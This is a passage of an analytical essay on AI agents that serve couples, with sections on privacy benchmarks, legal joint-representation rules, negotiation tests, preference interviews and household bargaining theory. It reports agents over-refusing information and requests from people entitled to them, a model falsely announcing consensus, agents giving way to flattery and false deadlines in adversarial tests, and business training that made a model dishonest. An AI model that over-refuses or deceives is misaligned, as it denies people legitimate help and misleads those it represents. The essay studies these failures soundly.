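GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed restricted information, but it also withheld it from about 40% of the people entitled to it. A shared agent like that would keep Ben's interview secret but might also refuse to tell Ana when the plumber is coming. Long use is also a concern, because Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth, and a household agent would run for years.

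The instruction task resembles an office more than a couple, because it has a chain of command. The meeting task is closer to a household, since it gives the users equal weights. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, did best, but one in five of its attempts failed. Llama 3 70B once announced a consensus on a time that a required participant had just ruled out. The scores also depend on which model plays the users. When three of the agents were tested with a weaker model playing the users, their success fell by 3 to 28 points, and their ranking reversed in the scenarios that stated everyone's availability at the start. Larger groups also did worse, so a couple should be an easier case than most of those tested.

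Yang and colleagues repeated the meeting task for four of the models, with a single organiser answering for everyone from the same calendars. Success rose by 15 to 32 points. Keeping track of separate people was evidently harder for the models than finding a time when everyone was free.

A couple could exploit this by making one partner the agent's only contact, and in many homes that would happen anyway because one partner already runs the calendar. The agent would make fewer errors, but it would receive Ben's preferences only as Ana reported them, which brings back the single decision-maker of the unitary model.

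Models can also make assumptions about who is in charge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower when the person with the most authority had a junior job title, even though its instructions said that titles did not determine authority. In a household, a model might assume that the higher earner makes the decisions about money.

### Lessons from lawyers who represent both spouses

Lawyers have long dealt with two principals at once. Kelly and Malloy (2026) write in *Joint Representation Pitfalls* that one lawyer commonly represents several family members in estate planning, which keeps costs down and makes it easier to share information.

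Most American states base their professional rules on models written by the American Bar Association (ABA). Under the ABA's *Rule 1.7*, a lawyer has a conflict of interest if representing one client is directly adverse to another, or if there is a significant risk that duties to one will materially limit the work for the other. The lawyer may then continue only on four conditions:

- The lawyer reasonably believes that they can represent each client competently and diligently.
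- The law does not prohibit the representation.
- Neither client is asserting a claim against the other in the same proceeding.
- Each client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing.

The New York City Bar Association (2017) cites authorities who hold that representing two spouses with common interests in estate planning does not always involve a conflict of interest. This suggests that a household agent should check for a conflict in each decision instead of classifying the couple once. The weekly shop rarely raises a conflict, but the job offer does because Ana and Ben rank the four options in opposite order. The agent could still compare rents and train times for both of them, but it should not argue for any option.

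FindLaw's *Dealing With Conflicts In Joint Representation Of Defendants In Mass Tort Litigation* quotes the ABA's definition of informed consent, which requires a lawyer to explain the material risks and the reasonably available alternatives before the client agrees. The explanation has to cover possible effects on loyalty and confidentiality. By this standard, Ana could not consent for both partners by ticking a box. A shared agent could meet the standard by talking to each partner separately during set-up. It would tell Ben that it will not argue his case against Ana's, that she may see what he enters, and that he could have an agent of his own.

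The legal rules are less helpful about secrets. *Chapter 5 Joint Clients* calls the ABA's provisions confusing because they advise lawyers to warn joint clients that there can generally be no secrets among them, but then apparently require lawyers to keep a confidence that one client does not want to share. Ben's interview would put a lawyer in this position. It would put a shared agent there too, unless the agent's designer decides before Ben confides anything whether the agent will keep one member's secrets from the others.

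TechRadar's *ChatGPT enters the group chat globally* reports that up to 20 people can join one conversation with ChatGPT, which keeps their private chats and personal memory out of the group. An agent designed this way cannot reveal an interview that one partner mentioned privately, but it may book the holiday for the same week. A compromise would let each partner block out dates without giving a reason, and warn both that the other can see everything else they enter.

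When joint clients become directly adverse, the lawyer must usually stop representing all of them, though *Chapter 5 Joint Clients* adds that clients can consent to such a conflict in advance. Under the comments to Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.7*, whether the lawyer may continue to represent one client depends partly on the duties still owed to the other. By the same reasoning, a shared agent should not automatically become Ben's when the couple separates.

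Giving each partner a copy of the shared agent is also unsafe, because each copy would contain what the other partner said in confidence. It would be better to close the shared agent, give both partners the joint records, and let each start a personal agent with only the private information they supplied themselves. Lawyers who break the rules can lose their licence, but couples who use an AI agent have no comparable protection, so they depend more on technical limits like these.

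### Loyalty in a personal agent

A personal agent avoids divided loyalty, but it still needs permission to act. Under OpenAI's specification, an assistant can suggest ways for a user to approach a peer they are having difficulties with, but it must never contact that peer on its own initiative to resolve the issue. So Ben's agent should not start negotiating with Ana's just because he complained about the holiday.

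During a negotiation, the agent has to resist the other side while staying useful to its principal. Li and Shi (2026) built a test of this in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*. The agent receives a briefing with private facts and limits, then talks to another language model that plays the other side and uses probing questions, flattery or false deadlines. In one case, the principal is asking $15,000 for a car and would accept $12,000, but does not want the buyer to know that.

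Li and Shi distinguish six failures. An agent can reveal a private fact, give in under pressure, hint that its principal is keen to settle, put the secret into an email or listing, or mishandle a third party's confidences. It can also refuse reasonable requests from its own principal, such as a summary of the principal's notes. If such refusals didn't count as failures, an agent could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

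They ran 13 models on 36 cases under three sets of instructions, and other language models judged whether the agent had harmed its principal. The judges found harm in at most 19.5% of runs for nine of the models, 46% for one, and between 53.6% and 75.3% for the other three. They flagged over-refusal in 67% of those three models' runs and leaks in 3%. For the nine models with the lowest harm rates, they flagged over-refusal in 14% of runs and leaks in 12%.

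Both kinds of failure would matter to a couple. If Ana's agent reveals that R, staying with part-time remote work, would suit her almost as well as Q, the town in between, Ben's agent has good reason to hold out for R. Ana also cannot correct her agent's mistakes if it refuses to discuss her preferences even with her.

Li and Shi then added seven rules of loyalty to the agent's instructions. The rules helped some of the better models, but those that refused too often either did not improve or got worse. The rules also led agents to mistake their own principal for the opponent. In a separate test, the agent refused its principal's legitimate requests in nine of 12 conversations. Labelling each message to show whom the agent was addressing reduced this to three.

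Several kinds of further training each reduced leaks but increased refusals, or did the reverse. Li and Shi conclude that the trade-off is a structural limit. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a few dozen cases and five failed attempts to avoid the trade-off, especially since their own labels reduced refusals without bringing back the leaks. One of the two works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that negotiates bills by phone.

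They also cite Anthropic's training of Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents, which inadvertently contributed to dishonest behaviour. Anthropic dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at getting good deals. In a household, tougher negotiation is not worth having if the agent also lies to its user's partner.

The loyalty rules have a more basic problem for couples. Under them, an agent treats the other side as a stranger whose reasons are bargaining tactics. If Ben's agent treated Ana's account of her career this way, it would misrepresent him, because his score for moving already includes some pleasure at her success. He may want to make a concession that counts as giving in under the test. His briefing therefore has to cover where he would gladly give way, as well as what to keep private.

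### How much to delegate

A personal agent can also help without negotiating on its own. In the *Choose Your Agent* experiment, groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player, so a trade could benefit both sides. Everyone played one game with the adviser, one with the coach and one with the delegate, and could ignore the help on any turn. Players could change the adviser's recommended move but could not take back a move the delegate had made.

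Afterwards, 44% of the players said they would choose the adviser if they played again, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none of them. One player liked the adviser because "I still have full control". But groups did best with the delegate. Groups in an earlier experiment without AI had achieved 54% of the largest possible joint gain. Access to the delegate added about 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for the adviser and less than 3 for the coach. *Choose Your Agent* describes the delegate's effect as significant in its abstract, but the p-value is 0.10 after correction for multiple comparisons, so the evidence is only suggestive.

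The researchers attribute this to players diluting good advice. When players asked the adviser for an offer, they altered it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 30.5% changed their own offer after hearing from the coach. Time pressure may have contributed, since players had 60 seconds per turn and the AI took more than 10 seconds to respond.

A couple's welfare also includes more than the size of the joint gain. The researchers suggest that the modest, even trades people favoured show trustworthiness. Anonymous players in a single session have little time to benefit from showing it, but Ana and Ben will negotiate again next week and may reasonably give up some efficiency to do so.

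*Choose Your Agent* proposes but does not test a compromise in which the agent acts alone and its user has a limited time to veto the action. On Thursday evening, Ana's and Ben's agents could agree who gets the car on Saturday, and the agreement would stand unless Ana or Ben objected by noon on Friday. OpenAI's specification calls for a scope agreed in advance, which can list permitted tools, a maximum cost and a time after which the agent must stop. Ben might let his agent trade car hours and spend up to $40 on taxis, but require it to ask before giving up his choir evening. Delegation is reasonable for small, reversible decisions like these, provided neither partner's agent is much more capable than the other's.

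### Mediators and families' reluctance to use them

The job offer is too important to delegate, and two loyal agents might withhold information that would help both partners. A mediator could talk to Ana and Ben separately, learn that Ana is almost indifferent between Q and R, and take this into account without telling Ben. But if the mediator proposes R right after a private talk with Ana, Ben can guess that she would accept it. The mediator should warn both of them before they start that its proposals may reveal what they say in private.

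*Choose Your Agent* cites earlier studies in which AI mediation made a group's consensus seem clearer and less biased, and AI moderation made negotiations seem fairer and more efficient. But a mediator that represents nobody still needs a rule for choosing between proposals. It will recommend P if it adds up the partners' scores, and Q if it uses the Nash rule with threat points of zero. Ana and Ben could find the mediator impartial without ever learning that its designer had chosen the rule for them.

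Many families may not want a mediator, although direct evidence is scarce. The couple who sketched a messaging assistant in the design study wanted it to help with conflicts but not to prescribe solutions. In the chip game, a fifth of the players rejected all three kinds of help, even though they were playing with strangers. One explained, "I don't trust AI bots". The players who rejected help had been less confident than the others before the game, so overconfidence does not seem to explain their refusal.

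People also have good reasons to be reluctant. *Choose Your Agent* cites research indicating that delegating shared tasks can make people less aware of what others in their group intend. When Ana explains over dinner why the job matters to her, Ben learns something he would miss if software settled the question overnight.

A mediator for couples should therefore begin with a small role, after screening for abuse. It could help each partner express their concerns and list the options that neither has ruled out. It would propose a settlement only if both asked for one. Either partner should be able to end the process without giving a reason, and the mediator should not report that as a lack of cooperation.

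### Who counts as a principal

In all three arrangements, somebody has to decide whose preferences count, and this can determine the outcome. Suppose Ana and Ben have a 14-year-old daughter who scores P at 10, Q at 40, R at 70 and S at 90. An agent that adds up only the parents' scores chooses P. If it adds hers with equal weight, S wins with 205 points and P comes last with 130, so Ana would lose the job. Equal weights would also give each parent a reason to recruit the daughter to their side.

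Both partners should be principals in any decision that affects them both. For children, the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child is a useful starting point. It gives children who can form their own views the right to express them on matters that affect them, and requires adults to give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity.

A household agent could apply this principle in stages, though the exact ages are a matter of judgement. Young children's needs, such as sleep and a school place, would limit the adults' options. From about seven, children could state their views, which the agent would record but not count as votes. A teenager could be a principal for their own activities and messages and have a formal say in moving house, while the parents kept the final decision on money and safety.

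AI companies' rules for minors mainly serve to protect them. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes giving teenagers stronger safeguards and encouraging them to seek trusted support offline when a conversation becomes risky. According to TechPlugged's *ChatGPT Group Chats Go Global With New Privacy Rules and Collaborative Tools*, ChatGPT applies stricter content filters to everyone in a group chat once a child joins. Google's CC admits only adults, which protects children from the agent but also means their wishes reach it only through their parents.

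Older relatives who depend on the couple for care are still adults with their own preferences. If Ben's mother lives with them and her memory is failing, she may be able to decide who visits her but not whether to sell her house. Guidance from PLI, a legal education provider, advises lawyers to assess a client's capacity for the particular legal task or document, and to consider the time of day, medication and outside influences. An agent could ask her in the morning about her plans, if that is when she thinks most clearly. Where she cannot decide, somebody with legal authority has to instruct the agent for her. That person may be Ben, who might also want her room as an office, so the agent should record what he asks for on her behalf separately from what he wants for himself.

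Paying for the agent is a poor reason for having more influence over it. Another ABA rule, 1.8, lets someone other than the client pay a lawyer only if the payer does not interfere with the lawyer's independent judgement. Software can give extra power to the person who set it up. In ChatGPT's group chats, TechPlugged reports, the creator is the only member whom the others cannot remove. Yang and colleagues argue that authority in a deployed system should come from an explicit policy based on ownership, delegation or consent, and that users should be able to contest the agent's decisions. Of these three bases, ownership is the doubtful one for a couple. If Ben opened the account, he can manage the password and the bill, but Ana should also have to approve any change to the weights, the list of principals or what the agent may read.

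## Finding out what each member wants

To negotiate well for Ana, her agent needs to know her preferences, but few people want a long interview before every decision. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents traded books on people's behalf, measured how much an agent learns about a person from a short interview.

### What an agent learns in five minutes

Employees in six of Anthropic's offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude about what they like to read. A Claude agent for each person then negotiated with the other agents on an open trading floor, aiming to get everyone a summer read they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books by their own interests. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking put the books in the same order as its person's in 61% of pairs.

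Ten books make 45 pairs. An agent that guessed at random would get 22 or 23 right on average, and at 61% it gets 27 or 28, so the chat added about five correct answers. An agent that knew the answer for 22% of the pairs and guessed the rest would also score about 61%. Anthropic fairly calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is a weak basis for settling a dispute. The figure also counts a pair the person hardly distinguishes as much as one they feel strongly about.

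Suppose Ana and Ben each have a personal agent with this accuracy, and the job decision has come down to Q, the town in between, and R, staying with part-time remote work. Ana slightly prefers Q and Ben slightly prefers R. If the agents' errors are independent, both agents are right 37% of the time. Another 48% of the time, exactly one is wrong, so both favour the same option. The agents would agree quickly, and one partner would get the option they like less, with no sign of a mistake in the negotiation. In the remaining 15%, each agent argues for what the other partner wants.

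The agents did well on the trading floor. According to Anthropic, the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their participants, and less because of how they traded. Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected outcomes more than the instructions did. For a couple, this suggests that interviewing each partner better would help more than coaching the agents in tactics. But the participants were an AI company's staff, and each had only one book at stake. Most people can say what they like to read, while where they want to live may depend on things they have not thought through.

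An interview has to cover a person's circumstances as well as their likes. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then made 186 deals without consulting them. One agent bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned. It had inferred his taste accurately but evidently lacked information about his belongings. A household agent could similarly learn that Ana loves concerts and book her one three nights in a row.

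However, information alone does not produce good deals. Unlike *Project Swap*, which concerned what agents knew about their own principals, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) looked at what they knew about the other side. Agents with accurate information about their negotiating partner's priorities formed beliefs about these early on, but did not reliably use those beliefs to get more of what they wanted. Making the agents fill in a template before each offer, listing what they would give and ask for, did not help.

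### An interview procedure

The agent should interview each partner alone, before either has seen the other's answers. If Ben hears that Ana ranks the move first, he may tone down his answers to please her or exaggerate them to offset hers. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2025) gives a workable interview format for a shopping assistant. Over five turns, the assistant asks about price range, brands, the most important features and urgency. It reuses the answers in a later session while checking for new needs. A language model played the shoppers, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how well real people answer. The agent can still adapt the questions to a couple's decision by asking what they can afford, what matters most to each of them, and how soon they must decide.

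Rankings should come first because they are easy to give, but they are not enough. Ana and Ben rank the four options in opposite order, so giving three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third would leave every option with three points. The agent also must not turn a ranking into scores by itself, because Ana's order would be the same if Q were almost as good as P or barely better than S. The trading agents in *Who Should Know What?* (2026) were told never to invent missing values or assign numbers to a ranking.

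To find out which it is, the agent can ask Ana whether she would rather have Q for certain or take a gamble between P and S. If she finds the two equally attractive when the chance of P is 57%, then Q lies 57% of the way from S to P, which agrees with her scores of 20 for S, 60 for Q and 90 for P. Many people find such questions strange. For smaller decisions, it is easier to ask how many free evenings a month Ana would give up to have the car on Saturdays. Money is a poor unit for a couple with a joint budget, since part of the $500 Ana offers would be Ben's.

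Next, the agent should show the member its summary and let them correct it. The member's approval doesn't prove that the summary is right. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants helped design agents to represent their preferences, then said how well the agents did. One said the agent had captured "pretty much 99%" after a few small additions, another put it at 90 to 95%, and a third at 80%. These were impressions, and according to the study's title, taking part may lead people to trust their agents too much. The agent can be tested better by having it predict the member's answers to some new choices before asking them. Even 20 questions are a weak test, because an agent guessing between two options would get 13 or more right about 13% of the time.

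Finally, the agent should record how sure it is of each preference. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) used a language model to choose between two summaries, or two image captions, on behalf of a person described to it. Depending on the person and the task, the model's choice changed with the order of presentation in 14 to 30% of cases. The researchers left those cases out when they counted wins. A household agent can do the same by posing each comparison in both orders and treating a preference that flips as unknown. Part of its record for Ana might then look like this:

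| Question | Answer | Source | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the four options | P, Q, R, S | Ana, same in both orders | High |
| Chance of P that makes the gamble as good as Q | 57% | Ana, who said 50% a week earlier | Medium |
| Whether she minds a longer commute | Does not mind | Ben, speaking for her | Ask Ana before using |

The agents would settle disputes over the first line differently from disputes over the second. If a proposal depends on whether Ana's figure is 50% or 57%, her agent should check with her before accepting it.

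### Wishes that already contain a concession

The book experiment took each person's own ranking as the right answer. In a family, that ranking may reflect years of deferring to others. The economist Amartya Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, argued that people in a weak position often limit their desires to what seems feasible, to avoid disappointment. Someone who has never had an evening to herself may sincerely say she does not want one. She is doing well if well-being is measured by satisfied wishes, but Sen held that an overworked or underfed person is deprived even if her wishes are satisfied.

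Other people do not separate their own interest from the family's. Observers of rural India reported that a typical village woman would either not understand a question about her personal welfare or answer it about her family's. Some scholars concluded that the idea of personal welfare did not apply there. Sen disagreed, arguing that illness or hunger harms a woman whether or not she thinks of it as her own loss. He also argued that such perceptions vary within a society and change when, for example, women take paid work, and that they help inequality survive because the people who lose from it do not object.

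Sen identified three influences on the agreements families reach. The first, the *breakdown well-being response*, is the effect of the threat point, meaning that a person who would be worse off if cooperation failed tends to get a worse deal. The second, the *perceived interest response*, is that a person gets a worse deal if they attach less value to their own well-being. The third, the *perceived contribution response*, is that a person gets a better deal if the family sees them as contributing more to its prosperity.

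The perceived interest response can be large when an agent applies the Nash rule faithfully. If Ana and Ben divide ten hours of car use and each cares only about their own driving, the rule gives them five hours each. Suppose instead that Ana values each hour Ben drives a third as much as an hour of her own. If she gets a hours, her gain is a + (10 − a)/3 and Ben's is 10 − a. The rule maximizes the product of these gains, so it gives her 2.5 hours. If she values his hours half as much as hers, it gives Ben all ten. The rule counts her pleasure in his driving as part of her gain, so it gives her fewer hours, although she would still rather have each hour of driving for herself.

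Household software could easily strengthen the perceived contribution response. Sen pointed out that paid work depends on unpaid work such as cooking and childcare, which people often do not regard as productive. An agent that reads bank statements will see Ben's salary but not the dinners Ana cooks. If the agent uses contributions to decide who deserves what, it has to ask both partners about unpaid work.

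Philosophers call desires that people have trimmed to fit their circumstances *adaptive preferences*, an idea Martha Nussbaum developed. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she described Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti found the abuse painful but thought of it as part of a woman's lot, and only later saw it as a violation of her rights. An agent that interviewed her in those years would have recorded no wish to leave.

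Overriding what people say they want is open to the charge of paternalism. If Ana says she would be content with R and her agent presses for P because it has classed her wish as adaptive, the agent no longer represents her, and it relies on its own reading of her, which may be little better than a guess. The philosopher Uma Narayan argued in 2002 that many women who accept restrictive customs see the disadvantages clearly and have reasons for accepting the trade-off. Adapting can also be healthy. Someone who turned down a job five years ago and has since grown to love the town really does prefer to stay. Nussbaum herself answered the charge of paternalism by arguing that public policy should secure people's options and let people decide whether to use them.

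As a middle course, an agent can ask each partner what they would want if the other had no objection. Suppose Ana first tells her agent that R is her favourite, but answers P to this question. Her first answer already contained a concession. If her agent opens the bargaining at R, Ben's agent may ask her to meet him halfway from there, and if she agrees, she will have conceded twice. Her agent should point out the difference in private and ask which answer to bargain from. She may still choose R, and she need not explain why.

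The question removes only Ben's objection, not what Ana has learned to expect from life, so it would probably not have changed Vasanti's answer. Facts that do not depend on anyone's wishes can help. Sen proposed judging well-being partly by what a person is able to do or be, such as being well nourished or taking part in the life of the community. An agent with access to both calendars could tell the couple that Ben had 11 free evenings last month and Ana had four, and leave them to decide whether that is a problem.

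### Counting one partner's welfare twice

When a concession comes from affection, an agent that adds up scores can count the same enjoyment twice. Suppose the couple is choosing between a concert and a football match on Saturday. Ben cares half as much about Ana's enjoyment as about his own, and Ana, this time, cares only about hers.

| | Ana's own enjoyment | Ben's own enjoyment | Sum | Sum if Ben's score includes half of Ana's enjoyment |
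|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 60 | 10 | 70 | 100 |
| Match | 20 | 60 | 80 | 90 |

If the agent adds up only each partner's own enjoyment, the match wins by 80 to 70. If it simply asks each partner for a score, Ben will include half of Ana's enjoyment in his, giving the concert 10 + 30 = 40 and the match 60 + 10 = 70. The concert will then win by 100 to 90, although Ben prefers the match even with his affection for Ana included. He loses because the agent has counted her enjoyment one and a half times and his only once. If Ana cared about him to the same degree, the match would win again, by 120 to 105. Unequal affection therefore distorts the result against the more generous partner.

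The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar objection to utilitarian policy in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, about what one gets for oneself, from external preferences, about what others get, and argued that counting external preferences gives some people's interests extra weight. But leaving them out altogether would ignore something Ben wants. If he would be miserable at a match Ana hated, the agent should have that information.

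The agent can ask Ben for two scores: how good the option would be for him if he set Ana's feelings aside, and how good it would be overall. It would use the first score to combine the partners' interests and the second to check that he can accept the result. People who do not separate their own interests from their family's may give the same number twice. The agent should then record that how much affection influenced the score is unknown.

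### Answers that come from someone else

A partner who runs the household calendar may answer for both. Ana might tell the agent that Ben doesn't mind missing choir. She may be right, and she knows him better than the agent does, but she also benefits if he doesn't mind. So the record needs a column for who stated each preference. The agent can ask Ben about what Ana said, but should not count it as his preference, even if she isn't misreporting on purpose.

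If nobody answers a question, the agent may fill the gap with a stereotype. Douglas Guilbeault, Solène Delecourt and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan reported in *Nature* in 2025 that when ChatGPT wrote and graded résumés, it assumed women were younger and less experienced and rated older men more highly. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), by Aleksandra Sorokovikova and colleagues, found pronounced bias in language models' salary negotiation advice, including lower suggested salaries for women. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, and neither study was about couples, but the salary result is close to Ana's case. An agent that assumes a woman is less ambitious could give the job offer less weight than she does, and she would never know unless the agent told her what it had assumed.

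Even an unbiased estimate of what the average person wants would often be wrong about an individual. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimated users' preferences about the style of AI answers, such as whether they like links, emoji and tables. For nearly all of these features, the spread between users was larger than the average preference. If preferences follow a bell curve, at least about one user in six wants the opposite of what the average user wants. The paper also found that 16% of users gave no weight to accuracy.

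Describing a person in words is another source of error. *The Missing Coefficients* rephrased the descriptions of the people its AI judge stood in for, and five of six reversals in preference survived. But in one case, the share of judgements that depended on the order of presentation rose from 49% to 73%. If Ben's agent works from a paragraph about him, its choices could depend on the paragraph's wording, so his own answers to specific questions are a safer basis.

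### Why two people's scores are hard to compare

Even if the agent avoids all these errors and both partners answer honestly for themselves, their scores may not be on the same scale, because some people score more harshly than others. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) had simulated users rate a personal agent's replies and compared each rating with one from a rubric that was the same for all users. One user rated the agent lower than the rubric 11.0% of the time, and another did so 21.5% of the time. The second user was harsher, so the same rating from each did not mean the same thing. A couple's scores can't be compared with a standard in this way, because there is no common rubric for how much a choir or a career matters.

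In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show one person's satisfaction to be greater than another's. In the 1950s another economist, John Harsanyi, replied that people make such comparisons all the time by imagining themselves in someone else's position, with that person's tastes.

A common shortcut is to rescale both sets of scores so that each person's worst option is 0 and their best is 100. This is less neutral than it looks, because it assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to both people. If the job is the chance of a lifetime for Ana, while Ben would merely miss his usual swimming pool, the rescaled scores no longer show that difference. Rescaling also makes the result depend on which options are on the list. For example, someone might add a fifth option, moving abroad, which Ana scores at 50 and Ben at 0.

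| Option | Sum of original scores | Sum after stretching to 0–100 | Same, with moving abroad on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: move to the new city | 120 | 100 | 132 |
| Q: town in between | 115 | 96 | 115 |
| R: stay, part-time remote work | 113 | 93 | 111 |
| S: stay, decline the job | 115 | 100 | 100 |

After stretching, P and S tie at 100. They would tie however strongly the partners felt, because each is one partner's best option and the other's worst. If the move abroad is added, it becomes Ben's new 0, which raises his score for P from 0 to 32, and P wins by 132 to 100. Listing the move abroad would therefore decide where the couple lives, even though neither partner wants it and it scores only 43 in total.

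If an agent does use such a scale, the partners should agree on the list of options before either of them scores anything. Fixed reference points also help, such as 50 for life as it is now, although 50 may then stand for a better life for Ana than for Ben. The agent can also follow Harsanyi's suggestion and ask each partner privately who would lose more if the decision went against them. Ana and Ben have lived together for years and can judge this better than strangers could. If both name Ana, the agent has some evidence for giving her scores more weight. If each names themselves, the agent should tell them that it cannot compare their losses, rather than add up their scores to settle the matter.

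## Deciding what happens if the agents do not agree

The Nash rule avoids comparing Ana's losses with Ben's, but someone has to specify the threat point, which is what happens if they do not agree. In the job decision, changing the threat point alone changed the outcome. If two personal agents start bargaining without a stated threat point, each will have to assume one, and they may assume different ones.

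### Divorce, uncooperative life or a fixed default

The bargaining models published around 1980 by Manser and Brown, and by McElroy and Horney, used divorce as the threat point. Suppose Ana and Ben are married and have $6,000 a month to share. If they divorced, paying for two homes would leave $1,600 for Ana and $3,400 for Ben. These figures cover everything the partners would gain or lose, converted into money. Staying together is therefore worth an extra $1,000 a month. If every dollar counts the same, the Nash rule divides that gain equally, so Ana gets $2,100 and Ben $3,900. If we instead apply the logarithmic utility from the earlier budget example to each partner's own share, Ana gets about $2,085, so counting every dollar the same makes little difference here.

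Divorce is a strange fallback for small disputes. In *Bargaining Power in Marriage*, Pollak (2005) doubts that couples settle what to have for dinner by threatening to end the marriage. He adds that in some societies divorce was legal but too rare to explain much about how couples shared things. England and Wales made divorce easier in 1857, but had fewer than 1,000 divorces a year until the First World War. Their population had reached about 36 million by 1911.

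Lundberg and Pollak (1993), in *Separate Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market*, proposed a different threat point, in which the partners stay married but stop cooperating. Each keeps to the tasks that custom assigns to their sex and decides alone how much to contribute to the home. Ana and Ben did something similar in the month when each controlled $3,000 and only she paid towards the flat. Theodore Bergstrom called such a marriage "harsh words and burnt toast". If this arrangement is worth $2,300 to Ana and $2,700 to Ben, they gain $1,000 in total by cooperating again, and the Nash rule gives Ana $2,800.

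The couple can also agree on a fallback in advance. If it leaves each of them with $2,500 when talks fail, the rule gives them $3,000 each.

| If there is no agreement | Ana's fallback | Ben's fallback | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | $1,600 | $3,400 | $2,100 | $3,900 |
| Uncooperative life | $2,300 | $2,700 | $2,800 | $3,200 |
| Equal fallbacks, fixed in advance | $2,500 | $2,500 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

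Ana's share in each row is

(6,000 + Ana's fallback − Ben's fallback) ÷ 2.

Only the difference between the fallbacks matters. Ben can therefore gain either by improving his own alternative or by making Ana's worse.

The law can determine which fallback applies, as Lundberg and Pollak explain in a book chapter, *Separate-Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market*. In the example, Ben would rather divorce than live uncooperatively, and Ana prefers the reverse. If either spouse can end the marriage alone, Ben would leave if the talks failed, so divorce is the threat point and Ana gets $2,100 a month. If both must consent, Ana would refuse, so living uncooperatively is the threat point and she gets $2,800. Requiring both to consent therefore gives her $700 more a month, even if the couple never considers separating.

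An agent that estimates these fallbacks from bank records can easily get them wrong. Pollak points out that bargaining power depends on what each partner could earn without an agreement, which may differ from what they earn now. Suppose Ana works 20 hours a week at $30 an hour and Ben works 40 hours at $20. He earns $800 a week and she earns $600, but on her own she could work 40 hours and earn $1,200. Skill at housework also adds to bargaining power, because a partner who can cook a good dinner in half an hour would manage better alone than one who can't.

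### When the option of leaving matters

In the divorce model, Ben gets $3,900 even though he would be better off staying for anything above $3,400. In a 1989 article, the economists Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton argued that this way of using alternatives is often mistaken. Under their *outside option principle*, a person's option to leave affects the bargain only if leaving would be better than what they would get by staying.

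In this argument, Ana and Ben take turns making offers and live uncooperatively until they agree. If both are patient, they will settle near $2,800 for Ana and $3,200 for Ben, which splits the gain from cooperating. Suppose each can also leave at any time. If divorce were worth $3,100 to Ben, Ana could ignore his threat to leave because he would get less than the $3,200 he already has in the bargain, which would stay the same. If divorce were worth $3,400 to him, the threat would be credible, and Ana would have to raise her offer to $3,400. She would keep $2,600, which is still more than the $1,600 she would have after a divorce.

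Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested the principle in a laboratory, where pairs bargained over a sum of money and one person could leave with a fixed amount. The principle predicted the agreements better than the conventional method, which treats the outside amount as the threat point. Laboratory evidence also gives a reason not to take either theory too literally, because the most common agreement when people bargain freely is an equal split, and some people accept one even though they would have done better with no deal.

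Divorce is the threat point if failed talks would end the marriage automatically, and an outside option if the couple can stay together on bad terms and resume talking later. Lundberg and Pollak's *Separate-Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market* questions whether a game of alternating offers captures marriage, which has no formal order of moves. But negotiating agents do need one, and their designer has to decide who makes the first offer, how long the agents may continue and what the couple does in the meantime. By doing so, the designer chooses between these theories, perhaps without realising it.

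### Evidence that alternatives shape what couples do

In 2002, Pierre-André Chiappori, Bernard Fortin and Guy Lacroix tested whether conditions outside a marriage affect how much each spouse works, using 1988 data on 1,618 American couples in which both spouses had jobs. A wife would presumably find it easier to remarry where there were more men. Each extra percentage point in men's share of the local population of the husband's age and race was associated with wives working about 18 fewer hours a year and husbands 45 more. The researchers also counted the provisions in each state's divorce laws that they thought favoured wives, such as strict enforcement of support payments. Each extra provision was associated with wives working about 46 fewer hours a year and husbands 81 more.

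They inferred from these hours that husbands transferred an extra $2,163 a year to their wives for each percentage-point increase in the share of men, and $4,310 for each favourable provision. Nobody observed the transfers, and the dollar figures depend on the collective model being right. Local job markets could explain the pattern instead, but single men and women did not show it.

Chiappori, Fortin and Lacroix concluded that the fallback could not lie only within marriage, because divorce law would then make no difference. The British child benefit reform suggests that the fallback is an uncooperative marriage rather than divorce. If mothers would receive both the children and the benefit after a divorce, paying them the benefit during the marriage does not change what either spouse would get by divorcing. The shift in families' spending on clothes therefore fits an uncooperative marriage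 better. Perhaps couples differ in their fallbacks, as Lundberg and Pollak suggest, or use different ones for different decisions.

A study summarised by the American Economic Association estimates that letting one spouse divorce without the other's consent raised wives' share of the couple's consumption from 39% to 41% on average. The gains were much larger for wives who were close to divorcing. This fits the outside option principle, because for a couple far from divorcing, a somewhat better life after divorce is still worse than staying married.

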